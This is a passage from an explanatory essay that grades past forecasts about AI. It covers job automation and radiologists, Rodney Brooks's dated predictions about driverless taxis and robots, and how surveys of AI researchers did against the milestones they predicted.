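A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Occupations with a probability above 70% held 47% of US jobs, or about 65 million. Those between 30% and 70% held 19%, and those below 30% held 33%.

Frey and Osborne tested the model by hiding half of the labels and checking whether it could reproduce them. It scored 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. This shows that the labels were consistent with the ratings, but not that they were right. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that nobody can know whether an occupation is automatable until it has been automated.

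The paper called the high-risk occupations "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". It made "no attempt to forecast" how many people would work in each occupation, and it left out any new jobs that technology might create. Newspapers still often reported the result as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear. The paper contributed to this reading, because it also said that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline and that computers were likely to replace most transport workers and the bulk of office support staff.

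The deadline implied by "a decade or two" falls between 2023 and 2033, so the estimate can't yet be fully judged. Frey and Osborne also predicted more specifically that legal writing and truck driving would "soon be automated, while persuading, for instance, will not". Language models now draft legal documents, but they have also been more persuasive than debate champions. Of the three human strengths on the list, manual skill has proved harder to automate than verbal skill.

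### Brooks and the groundskeepers

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) answered a MarketWatch story saying that robots would take half of today's jobs in 10 to 20 years. The story's graphic seemed to show the number of US grounds and maintenance workers falling from 1 million to 50,000. Brooks asked how many robots were doing such work and how many realistic demonstrations there had been, and answered "ZERO" to both. The drop in the graphic is exactly 95%, which looks like one of Frey and Osborne's probabilities misread as the share of jobs that would be lost.

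The deadline for the forecast Brooks attacked is still ahead, between 2027 and 2037, but he is very likely right. The United States still has around a million grounds workers. To reach the predicted 50,000 by 2037, that number would have to fall by about 24% every year from now on.

One reader objected that robotic lawnmowers already existed. Brooks replied that he had owned one in about 2000, and that mowing a home lawn is much simpler than professional groundskeeping. As a comparison, he described a machine that his company iRobot built in the 1990s to sweep, wash and polish store floors. No customer adopted the automatic version, but iRobot licensed a hand-operated one that did all three steps with a third of the labor. This supports Brooks's view that robots are hard to put to use. It also shows that a machine can remove two-thirds of the work without taking over anyone's whole job, an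 effect that counting robots would not measure.

### Two polls about work

For *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), 1,896 people told Pew Research Center whether they expected AI and robots to have "displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". They split 48% yes to 52% no, which gave readers little indication of which outcome was more likely.

Pew called this a canvassing because the sample was not random. It invited people widely quoted as technology builders or analysts, or who had made insightful predictions in its earlier rounds, and answering was voluntary. Many respondents were not AI researchers. Those named include internet engineers such as Google's Vint Cerf, a media psychologist, a retired army colonel and a retired European Union official. The reporter John Markoff objected that the form lacked the answer he thought correct, "too hard to predict".

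Nobody can count every job that technology has created, so the question has no exact answer. The nearest available measures support the 52%. In 2025 the United States had nearly 20 million more jobs than in the summer of 2014, and unemployment was below 5%. If AI and robots destroyed far more jobs than they created, other parts of the economy must have made up the difference.

Some of the 52% were right for reasons that now look weak. One respondent thought machines would be unable to provide services that require thinking, creativity and problem-solving. David Clark of MIT gave a better reason, which was that he did not expect devices to be "truly autonomous" by 2025. He thought they would improve services while needing as much human involvement as before. Jari Arkko, an internet engineer at Ericsson, pointed out that companies would take a long time to deploy such technology widely, however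 good it was.

In early 2017, Walsh asked three much larger groups which of Frey and Osborne's 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. Each person classified ten occupations at a time, starting with those Frey and Osborne's model rated most and least at risk.

| Group | People | Average number at risk, out of 70 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 41% |
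| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 44% |
| Readers of a news website | 473 | 36.5 | 52% |
| Frey and Osborne's labels | – | 37 | 53% |

The readers differed from each group of experts by far too much for chance to explain, but chance could easily explain the small difference between the two expert groups. The readers' close match with Frey and Osborne is less impressive because they had just read about that study in the article that led them to the survey. The experts were more cautious than the readers, but they still thought that over 40% of these occupations were at risk, which is much closer to Frey and Osborne's estimate than to Brooks's view.

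People who expected human-level AI later also tended to classify fewer occupations as at risk, so views on jobs in this group partly followed views on capability, and Ng was not typical. But Walsh asked which occupations machines might take over, not how many people would be out of work. He stressed that new jobs, economic growth and aging populations would also matter, and called the net effect an open question. His experts' predictions can't be fully judged until 2037.

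### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, was far more definite. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training them because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. Ng also named medical imaging that year as an area where AI would replace jobs.

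Ten years later, American hospitals have too few radiologists. The number in active practice has grown by about 10% since 2016, according to an economist quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 openings, and 1,470 of them had been listed for more than 60 days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 31,960 radiologists in May 2023, excluding the self-employed.

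Hospitals have done the opposite of what Hinton advised. US training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. They offered 1,241 in 2026 and filled 97.6% of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the Mayo Clinic went from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to more than 400, and that its radiology department also began using more than 250 AI models. Mayo's growth is not typical, since the number of radiologists per 100,000 people nationally rose only from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

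Researchers disagree about how fast demand is growing. A 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum, led by the Harvard economist David Cutler, argued that declining use of scans had let the country manage without more radiologists. *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026), which gives a radiology research institute's reply, points out that the article relied heavily on data ending in 2016 and that radiologists' workload has since reached record levels. The institute has ties to the profession and so an interest in finding a shortage, but its newer data are a good reason to prefer its account. Neither side attributes the size of the workforce to AI.

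There is also a shortage of the technologists who operate the scanners. According to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of them than a labor market of its size would normally have. One of Pew's respondents had named X-ray technician as a job that automation was already taking.

Hinton later explained that he had meant only image analysis, and said that he was right about the direction but wrong about the speed. His claim about image analysis has some support. AI models have beaten radiologists on benchmark tests since 2017, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of the Works in Progress article. But their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. His advice about training radiologists was wrong, and a young doctor who followed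 it would have given up one of the best-paid careers in medicine.

### The labor market at the end of 2026

The whole economy shows no sign of mass unemployment either, although hiring has been weak. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and that the government lowered its figures for the previous two months by 78,000. Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%. Job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, and the economist Dean Baker said in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that with almost no net immigration this was enough to keep unemployment from rising.

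A low unemployment rate can hide lost jobs if people give up looking for work. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force had shrunk by a million over the previous year. Even if all of those people had kept looking and found nothing, the rate would still have been low, at about 4.6%.

Snap and Block have both given AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. Such statements are weak evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and a company that quietly stops hiring because of AI has no layoffs to explain. The AI boom also creates some work. Rainey credits heavy AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

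### Young workers

The most disputed evidence concerns people starting their careers, who often do routine tasks that a language model can do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that after late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations where AI could do the most work, relative to those where it could do the least. Older workers in the same occupations did not see such a decline.

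Technology companies may have cut jobs because they hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates then rose, rather than because of AI. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, so that a bad year for the whole firm would not distort the result. This does not fully solve the problem, because a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring beginners first, with or without AI.

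Other studies found little or no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. It found no significant effect on either and ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed in a way that suggested disruption by AI. In March 2026, Anthropic researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but did find tentative signs that hiring of young people into those jobs had slowed.

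These results conflict less than they seem. People aged 22 to 25 are a small part of most occupations, so employers could hire far fewer of them without changing the average much. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, and both countries' data mostly come from before AI agents could finish a day's work. AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young people to enter a few occupations, but nobody has yet found a large effect on workers as a whole.

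### Why the skeptics did better here

People who expected few job losses by now have mostly been right, including some who badly underestimated what AI would be able to do. One explanation is that jobs involve more than their most visible task. Radiologists, for example, spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, according to Slashdot, and the rest on work such as talking to patients, teaching and administration.

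This explanation needs something else to be true as well. Suppose that AI took over all the image reading and that the time saved went entirely into the other work. The number of radiologists needed, compared with before, would be

(1 − 0.36) × growth in demand

If demand did not grow, hospitals would need 36% fewer radiologists. Demand would have to rise by 56% to keep all of them employed (1/0.64 = 1.56). Radiologists' other tasks would keep the occupation from disappearing, but the number of jobs would still fall unless demand rose or AI saved less time than this. Frey and Osborne had also anticipated part of the objection, since they gave the label 1 only to occupations in which they thought machines could do every task. If they made a mistake, it was to trust short job descriptions.

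Slow adoption is a different explanation, and it would apply even to a job with a single task. In 2017 Brooks described factories that still ran Windows 3.0, released in 1990, and used controllers based on a 1968 design. A major manufacturer of this equipment had told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. In medicine, rules and habits add to the delay. Only 48% of radiologists use AI at all. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be liable if an AI missed a diagnosis. If slow adoption is the main explanation, jobs should disappear first where companies can install AI without new machines or new laws, as in call centers and entry-level programming.

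The effect may also be late, because AI able to do much of a job is so new. Brooks gave a reason to take this seriously when he quoted Amara's law in the same essay: we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example was computers, which people in the 1950s feared would take every job. Computers had little direct effect on most people's lives for about thirty years, then spread into almost everything over the next thirty.

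Computers did not cause mass unemployment in that second period either, but an economist at Asilomar pointed out that the history of horses is less reassuring. The stirrup made horses more useful, and the railroad left them plenty of shorter trips, so the number of horses grew after both inventions. Then the car reduced it, which someone who had studied only the first two inventions would not have expected.

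The three explanations lead to different predictions for the next few years. If most jobs contain enough work that AI can't do, and demand grows, employment in exposed occupations should hold steady or grow, as it has in radiology. If slow adoption is limiting job losses, they should spread gradually as companies replace old systems and governments change their rules. If the effect is only delayed, hiring should also weaken for workers in their thirties and forties as agents take on longer tasks. The data through November 2026 are not yet enough to distinguish between these explanations.

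## Were they right about driverless cars and robots?

Skeptics' predictions have been more accurate about driverless cars and robots than about any other subject, except perhaps jobs. They are also easier to check, because Rodney Brooks made dated forecasts and has graded them publicly every year since.

### Brooks's list

Brooks (2018) published *My Dated Predictions* on January 1, 2018, with one table each for self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He started from the observation that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after somebody first shows that it works. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) explained that he had seen "an immense amount of hype" about all three areas. Some of it was fear, such as the belief that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs.

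The forecasts use three kinds of date. "NET 2028" means "no earlier than 2028". "BY 2031" means the event will happen by that year. "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050, when Brooks would be 95. A few forecasts have both a NET and a BY date, which together form a window.

Brooks promised to review the list every January for 32 years. In the first review, Brooks (2019) introduced a color code, with green for correct forecasts, red for those that were too pessimistic and blue for those that were too optimistic. According to Brooks, a tally from about 2021 had 14 greens, one red and the first blue. In January 2025 he added another verdict, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but are not what companies had promised.

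In the summer of 2026 Brooks closed seven more forecasts before their dates had passed because he considered the outcomes certain. That left 19 open, five of them marked NIML ("not in my lifetime") and none with a date before 2030.

Brooks is the only official scorer of his own predictions, which is a weakness. In January 2026 he wrote that he had never changed their wording or dates. But his 2026 tables give 2021 as the earliest date for the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops and limited hours, while his 2019 table gives 2022. This is probably a copying mistake, and most of the predictions match in both versions.

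### Four forecasts and what companies promised

Car companies were much more confident than Brooks. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Since 2017 Brooks has kept a chart of 20 promises by executives. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he found that companies had kept none of them, even late. He uses a strict definition of driverless, so a more lenient judge might count a few as late successes.

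| Brooks's forecast | Date | What companies promised or showed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo planned more than 20 additional cities in 2026, some of them abroad | Waymo operates in 15 US cities |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | One chief executive expected humanoid robots in 10% of US homes by 2030 | No reliable demonstration of even one of the tasks |
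| A robot that carries a package from the vehicle to inside the front door | NET 2028 | A carmaker and a robot company filmed a staged delivery in 2019 | No plausible demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Chief executives said their robots would soon do most of what people can do | Slow pinching grips, often with a person in remote control |

The taxi forecast is the closest of the four. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, served five US cities at the end of 2025. By late October 2026 it was in 15 and listed 15 more as "up next", according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* reports that Waymo opened there in September with a few dozen cars, a month after Amazon-owned Zoox began charging for rides in the city.

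A robotaxi service may cover only part of a city. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that an October expansion extended the San Diego service north to La Jolla and let Nashville riders reach the zoo for the first time.

Brooks closed this forecast because he expected Waymo to finish 2026 in ten cities and did not see how it could grow fivefold to 50 in 2027. Waymo passed ten well before the end of 2026 and is now in 15. To reach 50 by the end of 2027, it must slightly more than triple, and it has just tripled in ten months. Another tripling would still leave it at 45, and some of those cities might not be among the 100 biggest. Brooks closed the forecast too early, but he will probably be right.

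Financial losses and public impatience could also slow Waymo down. Hong notes that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo stopped using freeways in May after several safety incidents and began to return to them at the end of July. Its cars also keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026) reports that traffic jams on July 4 and failures during power outages have brought the company public scrutiny in San Francisco.

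Robots that care for people are much further away. Brooks wrote in 2026 that nobody had shown a robot that could, "again and again", help a person out of bed, wash them or help them use the toilet. One obstacle is weight. Brooks estimates that the danger a walking robot poses to people nearby rises with roughly the cube of its weight, so a robot twice as heavy is about eight times as dangerous. Manufacturers have responded with lighter robots, but a light robot cannot hold up an adult who is about to fall.

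Brooks now runs a company that makes warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to doubt humanoid ones. But people who build humanoids have made similar remarks. He quotes a Wall Street Journal story from December 2025 in which a technology chief at Agility Robotics said the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

In the 2019 film, a humanoid robot got out of a van and delivered a package to a front step. The sidewalk was wide, with one scooter in the way, and the robot had only three steps to climb. Brooks thinks robots are not much closer to doing even that reliably. The small food delivery robots on some city streets do not count, because each trip involves at least three people: one loads the food, the customer takes it out, and a remote operator steps in when there is a problem.

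Of the four predictions, the one about robot hands has the latest date. Brooks noted in 2018 that the robot hands in wide use had not improved in 40 years. In 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He therefore seems to think a dexterous hand is unlikely to arrive before 2030, but he has not said what would count as one. People could easily disagree about a hand that manages some household tasks and fails at others, as they have about Waymo.

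### Did Waymo arrive eight years early?

Brooks forecast that no big American city would have a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" before 2032, even one limited to part of the city. He noted beside the forecast that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this with human drivers. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years ahead of his date. He still did not mark himself wrong, and in 2026 he used Waymo as an example of "hemming and hawing".

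Brooks's main reason is that people help the cars. He describes three groups. Customer agents take calls from passengers. Remote staff can tell a car, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers go out to close doors that passengers left open.

A power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed that the cars sometimes depend on this help. Waymo had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came faster than the staff could answer, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo later changed the software so that the cars could act more decisively in an outage.

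Brooks raised this objection before Waymo succeeded. In January 2019, when every announced service still had a safety driver on board, he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". This was a year after he made the forecast, but well before he had a reason to defend it.

The case against Brooks is that Waymo's remote staff do not drive. They answer a question or suggest a path, and the car steers and brakes. Brooks himself says this differs from a driver taking back the wheel. He wrote in January 2026 that robotaxis were believed to need such help "every few miles", but later figures from California's regulator suggest a much lower rate. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles between July and September. That is about one every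 206 miles, or four for every 100 rides. The count may leave out advice given to moving cars, but such advice would have to be very common to raise the rate to one every few miles.

Brooks also objects that Waymo does not quite offer "arbitrary" stops. On the roughly two dozen rides he took in San Francisco in 2025, Waymo chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him right at his house.

| Standard for success | Does Waymo meet it? | Result for "no earlier than 2032" |
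|---|---|---|
| Nobody drives, in the car or remotely, and passengers can travel between most places in the service area | Yes, by 2024 | Wrong by about eight years |
| Nobody can give the car instructions remotely | No | Not wrong so far |
| The car stops exactly where the passenger wants, as a taxi driver usually would | No | Not wrong so far |

His score depends heavily on the standard. Suppose "no earlier than 2032" meant a 5% chance of an earlier arrival. Under the first standard, the forecast has a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, close to the worst possible. Under the other two, it will score 0.0025 if nothing changes before 2032.

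The first standard is the fairest because Brooks was forecasting a service, and he compared it with Uber rather than with a particular level of autonomy. Passengers now use Waymo much as they use Uber, and by Hubbard's count it gave more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. They may have to walk a little way from the car, but that shortfall is small compared with an error of eight years.

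Brooks has also been inconsistent. When he closed the 50-city forecast, he agreed to count "Waymo style services" with remote helpers, because he expected to be right anyway. Under that rule, the 50-city forecast was probably right, but his 2032 forecast was a clear miss.

Brooks's point about the human helpers does matter to whether driverless taxis will make money. Companies wanted to save the driver's pay, and paying remote staff uses up part of that saving. Hubbard found that requests for help rose in line with miles driven, including miles without a passenger, which made up 47.9% of all miles driven. Brooks may therefore turn out to be right about how hard the business is, although people could use driverless taxis sooner than he predicted.

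### Why a "no earlier than" forecast is hard to get wrong

Most of the dates on Brooks's list are NET ("no earlier than") dates, which are wrong only if the event happens sooner. In 2018, Brooks said that driverless taxis would reach 50 cities no earlier than 2028. Another person could have said no earlier than 2060, and a third could have said never. If the taxis have not reached 50 cities by January 2028, all three will have perfect records. The person who said "never" will keep that record until the taxis reach 50 cities, even if this happens in 2029, only a year after Brooks's date.

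A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast counts as correct however late the event comes, so a forecaster can be marked right even after expecting far too much. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and some readers in 2018 took offense at his pessimism. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%. Brooks marked the forecast correct while calling it "probably wildly optimistic". He had already begun using a paler shade of blue in 2019 to mark NET forecasts that proved correct but whose events had still not happened years later.

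A correct "no earlier than" (NET) forecast is more impressive when informed people publicly expected the event sooner. Brooks's forecasts about driverless taxis meet this standard, because executives were promising the taxis within a few years and investors believed those promises. He also forecast that no regular Hyperloop service, which would carry passengers through tubes at very high speed, would run between two cities in his lifetime. That forecast is less impressive because it needed only one unproven technology to fail.

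Asking for a window rather than a single date fixes most of the problem. Statisticians score a window by adding its width to a penalty for missing it:

score = (end − start) + (2/α) × (years by which the event misses the window)

Here α is the probability the forecaster gives to the event falling outside the window, and a lower score is better. Brooks's window for dexterous hands runs from 2030 to 2040. If he is 80% sure of it, α is 0.2 and each year outside it adds 10 points. If the hands arrive in 2035, he scores 10, and if they arrive in 2045, he scores 10 + 10 × 5 = 60. Someone equally sure of a window from 2030 to 2100 would score 70 in both cases. A NET date on its own has no end, so it can never get a good score.

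### How Brooks did when he had to name a deadline

Brooks's BY dates are a harder test because they fail if nothing happens. Few of them concern AI, so the table includes the ones about space travel. It leaves out two forecasts he did well on, his "next big thing" by 2027 and his 2025 date for a conversational agent.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Academics start to discuss the limits of deep learning | 2017 | Already true when he published it |
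| The technical press reports on those limits | 2018 | Right |
| A private company launches people on a suborbital flight | 2018 | Right: Virgin Galactic did it on December 13 |
| The popular press starts running stories that the era of deep learning is over | 2020 | Wrong in substance |
| A US rocket again takes people into orbit | 2021 | Right: SpaceX did it in May 2020 |
| Two different companies have done so | 2022 | Wrong: Boeing followed in June 2024 |
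| Suborbital tourist flights take place more than once a week | 2026 | Wrong: neither company is flying tourists |

The first of these was not a forecast, since its deadline had passed the day before he published the list. Of the other six, he got three right and three wrong. The sample is small and half the items are easier than the others, but this is much worse than his nearly perfect record on NET dates. In both of his misses about space, he expected progress too soon.

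On deep learning, by contrast, Brooks was too skeptical. Read literally, his forecast was almost certain to come true, because a couple of newspaper articles would satisfy it. In January 2019 he could already point to essays in the New York Times and The Atlantic about what deep learning could not do, but he admitted that more than 99% of popular stories leaned toward treating it as a historic breakthrough. A reader in 2018 would have taken the forecast to mean that enthusiasm for deep learning would soon fade. Instead, OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and Brooks now describes language models as built on the same kind of network with many more layers.

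Brooks made a similar mistake later, in a prediction outside his dated list. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted his warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". The warning can't be scored because the original included the word "may", but the opposite happened in the following years. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, mostly on computing infrastructure for its AI plans.

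The columnist also suggested that skeptics might feel "ultimately validated" because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. Authorities had ordered this of Cruise, a General Motors company that suspended its service in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors shut the service down for good a year later, but Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and has since expanded to many more cities.

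## Did surveys of researchers do better than the public skeptics?

Surveys reached hundreds of researchers, rather than the few whom reporters quoted, and asked for dates and probabilities that can be checked against what happened. The surveyed researchers judged the overall pace of AI better than the most quotable skeptics did, but they were poor at predicting which problems AI would solve first. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 have made that weakness much more obvious.

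### The survey of 2016

Katja Grace and four colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 answered in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents had fewer citations on average than nonrespondents (about 2,700 against 4,500) and somewhat less experience. The other differences were small.

Oren Etzioni's poll a few months earlier had contained one question about superintelligence. This survey also covered 32 narrow milestones, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording of each. The laundry milestone required a robot to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". A milestone counted as feasible if a leading, well-funded lab could achieve it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to.

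Each person judged four milestones, chosen at random. Half estimated the years by which each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that each would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

In the first group, the median forecast for an even chance of success was three years away for winning the World Series of Poker, four for beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and seven for writing a good high school history essay. Only four milestones had medians more than ten years away: translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual text (20 years), writing a best-selling story (30), matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition for North American undergraduates (35), and proving theorems fit for top journals (50).

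These medians come from few people. Only 31 researchers judged the theorem milestone, so the 50-year figure reflects the views of about 15.

### The score in 2023

In early 2023, Patrick Levermore (2023) compared the forecasts of the group that had named years with what AI developers had publicly achieved. About six and a half years had passed, but he used the forecasts for the first five and a half because "feasible" allowed a lab a year to do the work. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, while the researchers' answers implied about 9. His table also shows how often milestones happened at each level of confidence.

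| Chance the researchers gave | Milestones | Happened by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% or more | 8 | 4 |

This is fairly good calibration, though the groups are small and the researchers were slightly too confident about the last one. To calculate a Brier score, Levermore rounded every probability to 10%, 50% or 90%, which gives

(18 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

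Of the milestones rated at 10%, 18 did not happen and 6 did. Seven more were rated at 50%, which gives each a penalty of 0.25 whether or not it happened. The last milestone, poker, was rated at 90% and happened.

Levermore also tested whether the researchers were too cautious or too bold overall. Their score would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to come 1.5 times sooner. Even shifts of 1.2 times made the score worse. This is the best evidence that the field judged the general pace of progress about right.

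The score is much weaker evidence that the researchers knew which milestones were more likely to be met. Someone who gave all 32 the same 28% chance, which also implies about 9 successes, would have scored 0.22. Rounding does not explain the poor result, because estimating the probabilities by drawing straight lines between the researchers' three dates also gives 0.22. Levermore thought the researchers had some sense of which areas would move fastest, since shuffling their forecasts among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and a shuffled forecast is easy to beat because it puts high probabilities on the wrong tasks. For comparison, Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored his own AI predictions at 0.22 and called that "slightly better than chance but not great".

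The result also depends on a few close judgments. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023), a second version of the post, gives a score of 0.19 instead of 0.21. Changing whether one milestone given a 10% chance counts as met moves the score by 0.025, enough to account for the difference.

Other judges disagreed with Levermore about individual milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted only two as achieved by January 2022, when the surveyed researchers had expected about four. These were poker and outperforming professional testers on all Atari games, which DeepMind's Agent57 had done in March 2020. Levermore marked the Atari milestone as not met.

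Scott Alexander, the blogger who had listed researchers worried about AI, used a simpler method. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in June 2023, he compared the researchers' median forecasts with the years in which he thought AI had reached each milestone. The forecasts were too early six times, too late six times, and right to the year for high school essays, which Alexander, unlike Levermore, counted as achieved in 2023. Angry Birds was the only milestone AI had failed to reach by the date researchers had given it a 90% chance of doing so. Alexander called the accuracy "mind-boggling", but reconsidered after looking at the next survey.

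### The Go forecast that nobody made

The researchers in this survey expected that it would take until 2027 for a machine to beat the best Go players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". People often misreport this as a prediction that AI would not win at Go until 2027, but AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey opened, and the question mentions both of them. Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games in his life, while AlphaGo had played about a hundred million against itself, roughly 2,000 times as many.

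The survey paper combines both groups' answers into a median of 17.6 years, or about 2034. Those who named years gave a median of 8.5 years, which falls in late 2024, and those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 10%. The 2027 date in the paper's summary is the forecast for driving a truck.

There is some truth to the story. In the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna recalled that many experts before AlphaGo had not expected an ordinary Go victory within a decade, though this was not a survey result. AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

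### The same questions in 2022

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked a new group of researchers from the same two conferences almost identical questions. This time the researchers did badly. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached by mid-2023, all of them earlier than the researchers' median prediction. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that soon.

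Several of the nine had already happened when the researchers were surveyed in 2022. The AI Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the researchers' median date for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. They gave 2025 for grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects and for writing simple programs, both of which Alexander dates to 2021. Respondents might reasonably have assumed that they were being asked about things that had not happened yet, and so read the questions more strictly.

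That excuse does not apply to five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, for which the median forecasts were between four and ten years. Alexander may have been lenient, because his nine milestones did not include transcribing speech or generating video from a new angle, both of which he had counted as achieved when scoring the 2016 survey. The 2022 median for both was 2027, so including them would have raised the total to eleven misses out of eleven.

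Researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2022 gave similar numbers of years for some milestones, but their errors were very different. Asked when AI would give good answers to factual questions that experts have not settled, both groups said ten years, which meant 2026 for the first group and 2032 for the second. Alexander judged that ChatGPT could do this in 2022, so the first group was off by four years and the second by ten. For easily searched facts, the medians were 5 years in 2016 and 4.5 years in 2022, so the first group was off by one year and the second by more than four.

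People who say "about five years" whenever a task sounds moderately hard will be right only when it is about five years away. The 2016 survey happened to take place about that long before ChatGPT. Alexander found that the typical median prediction had moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. That is halfway between no shift, which we would see if researchers stuck to a date, and the six-year shift we would see if they always named the same number of years.

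The researchers surveyed in 2022 did badly on tasks that AI was about to perform or had already performed, but they were much more realistic about mathematics than their predecessors. Between 2016 and 2022, the median predicted date for the Putnam competition moved from 2051 to 2027, and the one for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. Most of the change on the Putnam had probably happened by late 2019, when Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers. They calculated that since 2016 the date for the Putnam had come 29 years closer and the date for theorems 12 years closer.

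*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI wide public attention. The predicted dates for 21 of the 32 milestones were earlier than in the survey a year before, but the average change was only one year. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also compares 18 of the milestones with their 2016 predictions. Fifteen now had later dates, although AI had improved greatly in between.

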